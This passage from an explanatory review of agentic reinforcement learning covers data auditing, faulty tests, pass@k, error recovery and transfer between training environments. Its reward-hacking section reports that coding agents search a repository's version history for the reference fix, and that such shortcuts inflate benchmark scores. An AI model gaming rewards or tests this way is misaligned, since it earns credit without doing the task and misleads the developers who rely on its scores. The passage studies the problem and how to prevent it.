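The audit kept 7,500 tasks, including 1,233 whose bug reports the agent had rewritten to mention something the tests required. Models trained on the kept tasks beat models trained on 7,500 rejected ones at all five checkpoints, by 1.3 to 7.5 points. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of auditing an ordinary collection, which contains sound tasks as well as faulty ones.

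A second experiment used the same tasks with different tests. The agent strengthened the tests for 4,889 loosely tested tasks, and the team trained one model with the old tests and another with the new ones. The model trained with the stronger tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 updates, while the other scored no higher than 55.5% in 350 updates. The model with the weaker tests appeared to learn faster during training, but some of its apparent skill was only in passing loose tests. By update 250, it had passed every attempt in a group on 40.9% of its tasks, compared with 29.0% for the model with stronger tests.

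It is less clear that better data helped in the longest runs. Training on unmodified tasks raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 62.0%, while training on audited tasks raised it to 65.0%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection, both versions scored 38.3%, up from 25.0%. The team used SWE-bench Verified to choose which checkpoint to report, and several settings differed between the two runs. Most of the project's comparisons rest on a single run each.

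The share of tasks found to be faulty also depends on how capable the auditor is. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models attack the tests of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing repair that behaved differently from the reference fix in 22.4% of tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 57.8%. Some of these differences may be harmless. Sonnet 5.5's repair behaved differently on a case described in the bug report in only 21.8% of tasks. Still, a stronger auditor than Qwen3.8-27B might have found that more than 30% of the Arctic-SWE tasks accept wrong repairs.

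### Tests that reject correct repairs

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, looked for both kinds of error in SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks. They counted a test as too strict only if it rejected an actual repair that followed the bug report. By this standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged had a test that was too strict.

In the training sample, these tests affected 74% of the tasks that the starting model never solved in eight attempts, but only 20% of those it sometimes solved. Many tasks on which every attempt fails may therefore be impossible rather than just hard. On one task, adding a sentence about the missing requirement raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

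The most harmful grading errors are in tasks with mixed results, so dropping the tasks that a model never solves doesn't remove them. GRPO learns almost nothing from those unsolved tasks anyway. In one task with mixed results, the model had to add a warning. The bug report did not give the wording, but the hidden test required the exact sentence that the project's programmers had used. All eight attempts in one group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced that sentence passed. Under the formula given earlier, those two would have advantages of 1.73 and the other six −0.58, so training would reward the model for guessing or remembering the sentence rather than for repairing the program.

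Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. They tested it on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on the second version of SWE-bench Pro:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests against wrong repairs | 62.6% | 57.3% |

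Training on the original tasks brought no gain on SWE-bench Pro, which differs from them in programming languages and harness. Faulty graders can evidently make agentic RL look as if it doesn't generalise.

The extra tests had no detectable effect, although about a quarter of the passing repairs had been wrong. Liu and colleagues did get a gain from stronger tests, but they strengthened the tests of every task, whereas the extra tests here covered only 143 of the 512 tasks and caught only a quarter of the wrong repairs. Their result also came from single runs, so chance may explain some of the difference.

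### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task. Coding agents can do this by looking up the fix they are supposed to write, because the containers used in training usually include the project's full version history. When Snowflake trained a 9-billion-parameter model without removing that history, the share of attempts that searched through it rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 updates. A few attempts had found the fix this way, and training reinforced the searching.

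The same shortcut can inflate test scores. Liu and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro with the history and the network available. The agent solved 65% of them, but took shortcuts in 19 attempts. When the team removed the history and the network, the agent solved 50%, and the team found no shortcuts. However, some tasks can't be graded correctly without the network. Rajan also cites research in which models that learned reward hacking in coding environments later misbehaved more broadly.

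Longer tasks give an agent more chances to find a shortcut. An agent with a 0.1% chance per turn of finding one that always earns the reward would find one in about 1% of 10-turn attempts, 10% of 100-turn attempts and 63% of 1,000-turn attempts. Honest success also becomes rarer as tasks get longer. The agent in the earlier example, which gets each step right 95% of the time, honestly completes 60% of 10-step tasks but only 0.6% of 100-step tasks. Shortcuts would therefore account for under 2% of its successes on the short tasks and about 94% on the long ones, where GRPO would mostly reinforce cheating.

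### Producing environments at scale

Dong and colleagues use language models to build environments automatically. They collect themes from descriptions of real tools and products, then have one agent search the web for data and arrange it into a database. Another agent writes and tests tools for the database. A language model then writes tasks, sometimes by linking tools into a sequence and describing a request that the sequence would fulfil. The team keeps a task only if an agent reaches a consistent or correct answer in at least two of five attempts. They produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools, and the tasks average more than 20 turns.

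As the number of environments grew from zero to 1,978, the average score on four sets of agent tasks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with the largest gains coming before 500 environments. Before reinforcement learning, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 40,000 example trajectories from a stronger model. The score at zero environments equals the average for plain Qwen3-8B on the same four sets, so the rise probably includes the effect of those examples as well as that of reinforcement learning.

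The paper's main results contradict the further claim in its abstract that the trained models outperform strong proprietary ones. On MCP-Mark, which tests work with real tools, the 14-billion-parameter version scored 13.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 53.1%.

Larger developers combine many environments in one training run. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Super model on about 1.2 million attempts, using 21 graders and 37 datasets. That is nearly 28 times as many attempts as the Arctic-SWE model needed to reach its best score on unmodified tasks.

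### Work that no program can check

Much valuable work has no test that a program can run. Even in software, one researcher told Barber and Denain, many solutions may pass the tests while some are better designed than others. The usual substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks the work against one by one.

Dong and colleagues use rubrics for some of their tasks, and give a reward only if the answer meets every criterion. If a judge were right 95% of the time on each of ten criteria, with independent errors, a perfect answer would earn the reward only about 60% of the time. An answer that failed one criterion would earn it about 3% of the time. Requiring every criterion therefore keeps bad work out but also rejects a lot of good work. These tasks also come with a known answer that the judge can compare with the agent's, while a judge of a business plan or a research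 proposal has much less to compare with.

Rajan's results suggest that judges make more errors than this. He asked a language model to judge whether new tests would block known wrong repairs, then ran the tests to check its answers. Even after he discarded tests that failed on the reference fix, the judge was wrong in 16 of the 42 cases he could settle by running code. For work that no program can check, such errors would go unnoticed, and training would teach the agent to exploit them. One alternative is to fine-tune the model on good examples, which Barber and Denain report is more practical when good trajectories are easy to produce but reliable graders are not.

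### Whether environments are the bottleneck

The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that reinforcement learning is hard to scale because it needs a steady supply of tasks. Pre-training could draw on the whole internet, but people have to build most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch. Tasks also stop being useful for training once a model solves them on every attempt. When Du and colleagues trained a model with one harness, the share of groups of attempts that provided no signal rose from 44.7% to 51.4%, mainly because the model had learned to solve more of the tasks on every attempt.

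Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. These prices are low compared with spending on compute. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI's research compute is projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026. The interviewees described quality control as the harder problem, especially managing the people who write tasks and preventing reward hacking. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to create, but that training on them transfers less well to other abilities.

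The Arctic-SWE results suggest that a shortage of tasks is not always the main obstacle. Trained on only 3,606 existing tasks with a more reliable training system, the model scored 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified. FrogNano, which started from the same model and generated new tasks during training, reported 61.5% after about six times as many attempts. But those tasks took minutes, and if a task takes two days, developers must wait months for a few hundred updates, even with a perfect supply of environments.

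## What training over many turns changes in a model's behaviour

When agentic RL succeeds, the model completes more tasks. It may have learned to do tasks it couldn't do before, or it may just do more reliably what it could already do occasionally. If training only makes existing successes more frequent, the starting model limits what the agent can do. Developers then have to raise that limit in some other way, such as by pre-training a better model or training the model to imitate a stronger one.

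### The case that training adds no ability

Researchers study this question with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 measures reliability. At large k, the measure shows how many problems the model can solve at all, however rarely.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@128 is nearly 100% because it will almost certainly solve both at least once in 128 attempts. Training then raises its success rate to 60% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Pass@1 rises to 30%, but pass@128 falls to 50%.

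Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, all with single responses. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition mathematics and tested it on 821 other problems from the same collection:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
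| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, while the untrained model solved those 19 and four more. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, raised pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) at every k, so a model can gain ability by copying a stronger one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar loss from training in a newer model, Qwen3-14B, whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

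Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce. They did not test agents, but they suggest that practice over many turns in an environment might enable a model to find solutions it could not produce before.

### What pass@k cannot show

Pass@k rewards guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) warns that a numerical answer with few possible values will eventually turn up by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the untrained model rarely solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such school mathematics problems, and for 5 of 6 AIME problems. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program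 has to pass a set of tests.

A finite number of failed attempts cannot prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. A problem that seems solvable only after training may therefore have been solvable before training.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that pass@k can also fall while a model is learning to solve new problems. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already practically 100%. More training on the problem can't raise that figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so the model loses rare successes on other problems. Most updates in standard training go to problems like this.

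Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more stopped being solvable.

The team then updated the model only on problems where all eight training attempts had failed, and its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the untrained model's. Ordinary GRPO provides no training signal on these problems, but a fixed penalty for every wrong answer makes the model's usual mistakes less likely even when there is no correct attempt to reinforce.

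The team's training method based on this idea raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. On the other three benchmarks, the method stayed within half a point of the untrained model. The experiments are good evidence that the loss of rare solutions can be avoided, but weaker evidence that training on single responses adds much ability.

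A model trained with the method in *INFUSER* (2026) stayed ahead of its base model up to k = 128 on four sets of mathematics problems, but the base model caught up at k = 4 on a general reasoning benchmark.

### Attempts and turns

An agent's success depends on how many attempts it gets and how many turns each attempt allows. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, introduced Pass@(K,T), the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds when each may use at most T turns. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent may need one search to identify the director and a second to look up that person. Making more attempts with one search each doesn't replace the second search.

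Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 200 search questions and tested it on 100 that needed two dependent searches. The trained model scored 33.5% with one attempt per question, slightly below the starting model's 36.3%, but 81% with 64 attempts, above the starting model's 77%. The researchers conclude that agentic RL adds ability on such questions.

That lead comes from five questions gained and one lost, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. GRPO is meant to raise success on single attempts, but this run lowered it, so the run may not be typical of successful training. The comparison with fine-tuning is somewhat firmer. The team fine-tuned another copy of the model on example searches for the same 200 questions. The reinforcement learning model solved nine test questions that this copy never solved, and missed only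 one that the copy solved.

*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in a bigger model, GLM 4.5 Air. After agentic RL, the model's best score in two attempts was higher than its best in sixteen before training. However, in Yue and colleagues' tests, the untrained model often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up, so sixteen may be too few to tell whether the original GLM 4.5 Air would also catch up.

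Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested up to 128 attempts. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested them in four environments:

- FrozenLake, the grid-crossing game, in a version without random moves, with up to 70 turns;
- DeepCoder-MT, in which the model submits a program, sees the test results and revises it, with up to 10 turns;
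- the multi-turn tool-use tasks of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), with up to 24 turns, for which the models trained in other tool environments, from *EnvFactory*;
- InterCode-SQL, which asks for database queries, with up to 10 turns.

The trained models continued to perform better as the number of attempts grew. The result also held for two other algorithms, two other model families, and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. This is the clearest evidence so far that agentic RL differs from training on single responses.

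The lead depended on having enough turns, though. The table shows the share of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts, with a quarter of the maximum number of turns and with all of them:

| Environment | Before training, quarter of turns | After training, quarter of turns | Before training, all turns | After training, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
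| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| BFCL | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

With few turns, training didn't help and sometimes made results worse. It hurt the larger model even more on DeepCoder-MT, lowering its score with a quarter of the turns from 42.8% to 31.5%. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible in so few turns, but a model can in principle solve any DeepCoder-MT or InterCode-SQL task with its first submission.

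Part of the drop may have occurred because the models were not used to starting with fewer turns. In training, they always started with the full number. The prompt stated how many turns remained, so they may have learned to pace themselves for a long attempt.

### Better recovery without better steps

If training had improved every action, the trained model should have done better with few turns too. To compare individual actions, Zhu and colleagues put the versions of Qwen3-4B from before and after training in the same situations, half taken from each version's attempts. They sampled 16 actions from each version and averaged their quality, which they could measure in two environments. In FrozenLake, they calculated the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards. In DeepCoder-MT, they used the share of tests each submitted program passed.

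They then repeated the comparison just after introducing a mistake. In FrozenLake, they made a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model alter the program so it passed fewer tests. They also let both versions of the model continue from these points to the end of the task.

| Measure | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in which the trained version acted better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
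| The same, just after an injected error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Success when continuing from an error, before training | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Success when continuing from an error, after training | 38.5% | 51.3% |

In ordinary situations, the trained version's actions were slightly worse on average. After an error, its actions were usually better, and it was much more likely to finish the task. Training may have made it less prone to self-conditioning, the tendency to make more mistakes after seeing earlier ones.

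Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their injected errors are only stand-ins for real ones. A program that a weaker model has damaged may be easier to repair than one that rests on the agent's own misunderstanding. A smaller test on BFCL used 191 failed tool calls that the models had made themselves. The trained version corrected 41.4% of them in its next action, compared with 27.2% for the version before training. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on artificial errors.

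Small models have plenty of room to improve at recovering from their own errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, without further training, made errors in 79% of its attempts on BFCL and 96% of those on τ²-Bench. Qwen3-8B later recovered from only about 19% of its faulty steps, according to a language model that judged the transcripts.

The trained version's advantage also appeared only in the later turns of an attempt. In early turns, it acted no better than the starting version, and sometimes worse. This may be the same effect, because an attempt has had more time to go wrong by the later turns.

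The quality of ordinary steps declined during training. On DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for whole trajectories rose by 0.331, while the average quality of single steps, measured on a fixed set of 512 situations, fell by 0.097. The same pattern appeared on FrozenLake.

This decline may not mean that the model became worse at programming or navigation, because training rewarded it only for finishing within the limit. A rough first program does not lower the reward if the model can read the test results and revise it, and neither does a detour across the grid if enough turns remain. Both still count as poor steps under the researchers' measures. Such habits are a problem when turns are scarce, and they are dangerous when an action cannot be undone, as Zhu and colleagues point out for financial and database operations.

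The way training assigns credit also affects whether a model's steps improve. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state, improved the model's steps in FrozenLake, and the trained model kept its lead with few turns. GiGPO brought no such improvement in DeepCoder-MT, where the same state seldom recurs.

### How recovery can look like new ability

Better recovery may be enough to explain why the starting models did not catch up, even with 128 attempts. Suppose both versions of an agent make an error on 10% of steps. The starting version repairs 30% of its errors and the trained version repairs 70%, and any error left unrepaired ruins the task. The effective failure rate is then 7% per step before training and 3% after it:

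| Steps in the task | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 128 attempts, before | 128 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 74% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 2.7% | 22% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.07% | 4.8% | 8.6% | 99.8% |

On the 10-step task, the starting version catches up completely with the trained version, so a researcher would conclude that training only improved reliability. On the 100-step task, the same training seems to have added an ability, although the starting version could already do the task about once in 1,400 attempts. As tasks get longer, the difference between doing something more reliably and being able to do it at all matters less in practice.

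The example also explains the effect of the turn limit. Repairs take turns, so an agent with only ten turns for a ten-step task can't repair anything, and both versions succeed 35% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues looked for similar compounding in the probabilities that the models assign to text. They first measured the negative logarithm of each action's probability under the starting model on Terminal-Bench. The average was 10.25 for the starting model's own actions and 12.20 for the trained model's, and the two ranges overlapped substantially. The difference makes a typical action by the trained model about seven times less probable, which is modest, but if the same factor applied at each of 50 turns, the whole sequence would be about 10⁴² times less probable.

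They then took complete trajectories, including the written reasoning, and added up the following difference over all turns:

log (probability under the trained model) − log (probability under the starting model)

The total was about 228 for the trained model's successful trajectories, which means the trained model was about 10⁹⁹ times as likely as the starting model to produce those exact texts. The total for the starting model's successful trajectories was only 26.

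These numbers overstate the difference in ability between the models. The starting model might complete the same task in different words or by another route, which the calculation doesn't count. A difference of 0.02 per token, which could come from style alone, adds up to 200 over 10,000 tokens. Most of the gap remained when Zhu and colleagues compared trajectories of similar length, but that does not rule out differences in wording. The analysis is consistent with the idea that training makes long successful sequences much more probable, but the scores with many attempts are better evidence for that idea.

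The compounding also weakens one of Yue and colleagues' arguments. They found that the trained model's responses to just two problems had low perplexity under the untrained model, and concluded that the untrained model could already produce those solutions. But perplexity depends on how likely the tokens are on average, so a long response can have low perplexity even if the untrained model would almost never produce it in full.

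### Training with different turn limits

Zhu and colleagues propose BudgetMix to make agents less dependent on a generous turn limit. For each group of attempts at a task, the program picks a limit at random, from 10% to 100% of the maximum in steps of 10%, and tells the model the limit. An attempt that runs out of turns receives no reward. The rest of the training stays the same, so developers can combine BudgetMix with GRPO, PPO or GiGPO.

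A model that sometimes has only a few turns during training can't rely on fixing its mistakes later, so its early actions must be better. With a quarter of the turns, BudgetMix raised the score of the GRPO-trained 4-billion-parameter model from 28.7% to 37.6% on FrozenLake and from 29.2% to 38.1% on DeepCoder-MT, which put it ahead of the starting model on both. Across both model sizes, all three algorithms and all four environments, the average gain over ordinary training was 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half and 4.0 with three-quarters. With all the turns, the gain was only about one point, but training on shorter attempts did not weaken performance on long ones. The quality of single steps stayed level or rose slightly during training, instead of falling.

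BudgetMix also takes relatively little compute, since its average turn limit is just over half the maximum. But Zhu and colleagues tested it only on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on the same kinds of task as in training, and never with more turns than the training maximum. Larger models may already make good early decisions and have less to gain. In all four environments, a bad move usually only wastes turns, so the results don't show whether BudgetMix would make an agent careful enough for work where a single mistake can't be undone.

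## Whether skills learned in one environment reach another

An agent that learns to recover from errors in one environment may not be able to do so in another, where the tools, observations and signs of failure are different. When researchers train small models in a single environment, very little of what the models learn carries over to other environments, and training sometimes makes them worse there. Developers who train on larger and more varied sets of tasks report broad gains.

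### Training in one environment

Xi and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models in one of five environments, then tested them in all five. Besides WebShop and ALFWorld, they used SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine, TextCraft, where it makes items from recipes as in the game Minecraft, and BabyAI, where it moves around a grid and handles objects. These are the average scores of the 7-billion-parameter model:

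| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 31.2% | 33.6% | 26.6% | 67.0% |
| WebShop | 86.5% | 33.3% | 40.8% | 24.1% | 79.2% |
| SearchQA | 47.1% | 46.1% | 35.3% | 16.8% | 80.3% |
| TextCraft | 38.3% | 32.2% | 80.9% | 31.5% | 78.0% |
| ALFWorld | 34.3% | 29.6% | 36.1% | 92.0% | 72.9% |
| BabyAI | 10.3% | 29.4% | 39.3% | 28.1% | 88.8% |

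Training raised the scores of the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models by 15 to 79 points in the environment where they trained. In the other four environments, the average change ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 6.7, depending on where the model had trained. Overall, these changes averaged a gain of 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger one.

Most of the larger model's gain came from BabyAI, where every kind of training helped. Excluding BabyAI from the test environments reduces the average gain to 1.7 points. BabyAI lists the available actions at each step, so an agent needs little knowledge of it to act sensibly. ALFWorld is much harder for an unfamiliar agent because it returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, with no hint about what to try next. Training in other environments lowered the ALFWorld score slightly on average.

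Gains carried over far better to new tasks in a familiar environment. When the researchers trained the larger model only on WebShop's easier tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%.

Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, the largest gain from transfer. The untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box, which returned many irrelevant products. After training on SearchQA, the model searched for the key details and picked them out of the results. But training on WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2.1 points, so two environments can require the same skill even if only one of them is good for training it.

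BabyAI training did the most damage, cutting the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on BabyAI's list of available actions and performed poorly without it. The smaller model's results don't fit this explanation well. The same training raised its WebShop score from 15.3% to 28.4%, but cut its ALFWorld score from 13.2% to 4.5%. It is therefore hard to predict in which environments scores will fall.

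The researchers also had another language model sort the failures by type. In WebShop, forgetting earlier results or repeating finished steps accounted for 4.3% of failures by models trained there and 21.9% of failures by models trained elsewhere. A model may learn to keep track of its work in one environment but be unable to do so when the observations look different.

### Adding more environments

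Xi and colleagues then trained models from one environment in a second, covering all 20 ordered pairs. The models mostly kept what they had learned first. Their scores in the first environment fell by an average of 2.0 points. The largest fall, about 9 points, was in TextCraft after training on SearchQA.

The paper's full results contradict its further claim that the model does at least as well in the second environment as it would have if trained only there. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the second environment's score was lower, and the average difference across all pairs was a loss of 2.3 points. The model can learn a second environment, but training in the first doesn't generally give it a lasting advantage there.

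Training in a second environment improved performance only slightly in the three that remained unseen. The average gain there over the untrained model was 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training in one environment. Training in one environment also still sometimes lowered scores in another. Training on TextCraft raised the WebShop score to 38.3%, but further training on BabyAI cut it to 23.0%.

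The order of training also mattered. A model trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6% on TextCraft, while one trained in the reverse order scored 25.0%. The researchers suggest that starting with the more forgiving environment works better.

In the same study, a model trained on a mixture of tasks from all five environments did about as well as one trained on the five in sequence. A developer who knows where an agent will work can therefore include all of those environments in training. But this result doesn't show whether skills transfer to new environments, because none of the five was left out of training.

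### Which environments do the least damage

The Meta study by Liu and colleagues asked which training environments best preserve a model's abilities elsewhere. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (the box-pushing puzzle) or SciWorld, a text simulator of a science laboratory. They repeated each experiment three times. The table shows success rates for the version of the model that had first learned from example trajectories, with the average change in the three environments not used for training:

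| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% | – |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% | −6.7 points |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% | −4.7 points |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% | −3.7 points |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% | −2.2 points |

Every score outside the training environment fell, so the best training environment was simply the one that did the least damage.

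Liu and colleagues explain the ranking by two properties. State information richness is how much information the agent has to process at each step, which they measure by the average number of characters in a state. Planning complexity is how hard it is to put together a long sequence of actions. They measure it by the average length of the starting model's attempts, counting each failed attempt as 50 steps, the maximum.

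Sokoban and SciWorld have fairly long states, at about 3,100 and 2,900 characters, and a fairly high average of about 44 steps each. WebShop also has long states but averages 34 steps. ALFWorld averages 42 steps, but its states have only about 1,600 characters.

Four environments are too few to test an explanation with two factors, as the researchers acknowledge. The second measure, "planning complexity", also depends heavily on how often the model fails. If the model succeeded about as often in these attempts as in the main tests, its successful attempts took between 7 and 8 steps in both Sokoban and WebShop. The difference in planning complexity between them would then come almost entirely from Sokoban's higher failure rate.

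The Sokoban result surprised the researchers because the puzzle is abstract. SciWorld, like ALFWorld, involves handling objects in rooms, yet the model did better in SciWorld after training on Sokoban (13.0%) than after training on ALFWorld (10.0%). Realism and surface similarity therefore seem to matter less than expected.

However, the model had also learned less from Sokoban than from ALFWorld. When Liu and colleagues doubled the Sokoban training, so that the gain in the training environment exceeded ALFWorld's, the SciWorld score fell to 9.7%, which eliminated Sokoban's advantage on SciWorld. Training on Sokoban still lowered the WebShop score much less than training on ALFWorld did.

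### Distracting text, warm-up and written reasoning

Liu and colleagues tested whether richer states help by adding irrelevant text to the observations in about half of the training attempts. In ALFWorld, for example, the text might mention that a wall is blue or describe a monitor showing a shopping page. The tasks, actions and rewards stayed the same.

When text was added to the observations during training, 11 of 15 scores in environments not used for training rose, three fell and one stayed the same. The average loss relative to the starting model shrank from 6.8 points to 4.0. This is better evidence than the ranking of environments, because only the observations changed. But just one of the 15 scores ended above the starting model's, so the added text mostly reduced the harm from training and taught the model little it could use elsewhere. The text may also have taught the model to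 ignore distractions, which is different from using rich information.

Fine-tuning on warm-up examples before reinforcement learning helped models keep their skills in the environments the examples covered. After reinforcement learning on Sokoban, the warmed-up model's WebShop score fell from 38.3% to 34.0%, while the score of the model without the warm-up fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. The WebShop examples were the model's own attempts, including failed ones, so practice at predicting what happens in an environment may be enough to protect a skill.

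The warm-up covered ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, but not Sokoban. When the researchers then trained on WebShop, the warmed-up model's Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the score of the model without the warm-up stayed at about 12.5%. Warm-up therefore protects performance in the environments a developer includes, but may make the model more likely to lose performance in others.

Forgetting may also explain the large fall without the warm-up. The model had learned WebShop in only 20 steps of reinforcement learning, and training on Sokoban may have erased this new skill before it was well established. In the experiments of Xi and colleagues, models trained until they had largely mastered WebShop kept nearly all of that skill.

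Liu and colleagues also switched off written reasoning during both training and testing. Scores in the training environment sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Scores in other environments usually fell, most sharply in WebShop after training on ALFWorld, from 30.5% to 1.0%. The researchers suggest that a model acting without reasoning learns shortcuts that work in only one environment. But reasoning may instead help at test time, because a model has more to work out in an unfamiliar environment. The comparison leaves out the starting model with its reasoning switched off, so it can't separate the two effects. Either way, written reasoning seems to matter most when an agent faces something new.

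### From office tasks to software

A much larger experiment produced gains in every evaluation. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, whose reward was described earlier, Mehta and colleagues trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 363 tasks in 27 categories. The tasks involved spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web browsers and command lines, but none were software-engineering tasks. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 turns. The agent used its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software.

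The team first fine-tuned the model on 3,000 successful trajectories from Kimi K2.6, then applied reinforcement learning. They tested it on 40 similar tasks left out of training and on five outside benchmarks:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Similar tasks left out of training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench (conversation and tools) | 54.8% | 60.1% |
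| Version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is the most impressive, because the model completed about 42 more of the 731 software repair tasks without having been trained on tasks of that kind. Its training did, however, include using a command line and handling files, which are both large parts of software repair.

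Mehta and colleagues compared a model's attempts at the same tasks before and after training to see which habits had changed. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The average repair shrank from 416 added lines to 112, and the model reread information it had already seen less often. These changes are consistent with more careful work, although a shorter repair isn't necessarily better.

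Similar changes appeared in office work. In one Toolathlon task, the untrained model divided the wrong way round when calculating a shop's conversion rate, and accepted rates above 100%. The trained model worked out the order of events from the data and divided correctly. In another task, the untrained model checked a library catalogue only against its own incomplete file of 44 books. The trained model compared two views of the source workbook and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors.

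If these habits caused the higher scores, they would explain how training on office tasks could improve software repair, since checking one's work helps in both. The reward encouraged tool use and a normal finish in low-scoring attempts, but did not directly encourage running tests. However, the researchers developed their categories while reading the transcripts and describe this analysis as exploratory.

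Three other limits matter more:

- The experiment does not separate fine-tuning from reinforcement learning. The model may have copied its habit of checking from Kimi K2.6, with reinforcement learning adding little.
- The results come from a single training run, and continuing for a second and third pass through the tasks made the model worse.
- The researchers work at Surge AI, a company that sells training data, so they have a commercial interest in showing that such data has broad benefits.

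Toolathlon, which showed the largest gain of the five benchmarks, was also not fully independent of the training. The team reused some of its tool servers and tool descriptions, and considered Toolathlon results when choosing the base model and the teacher.

### Separating reinforcement learning from imitation

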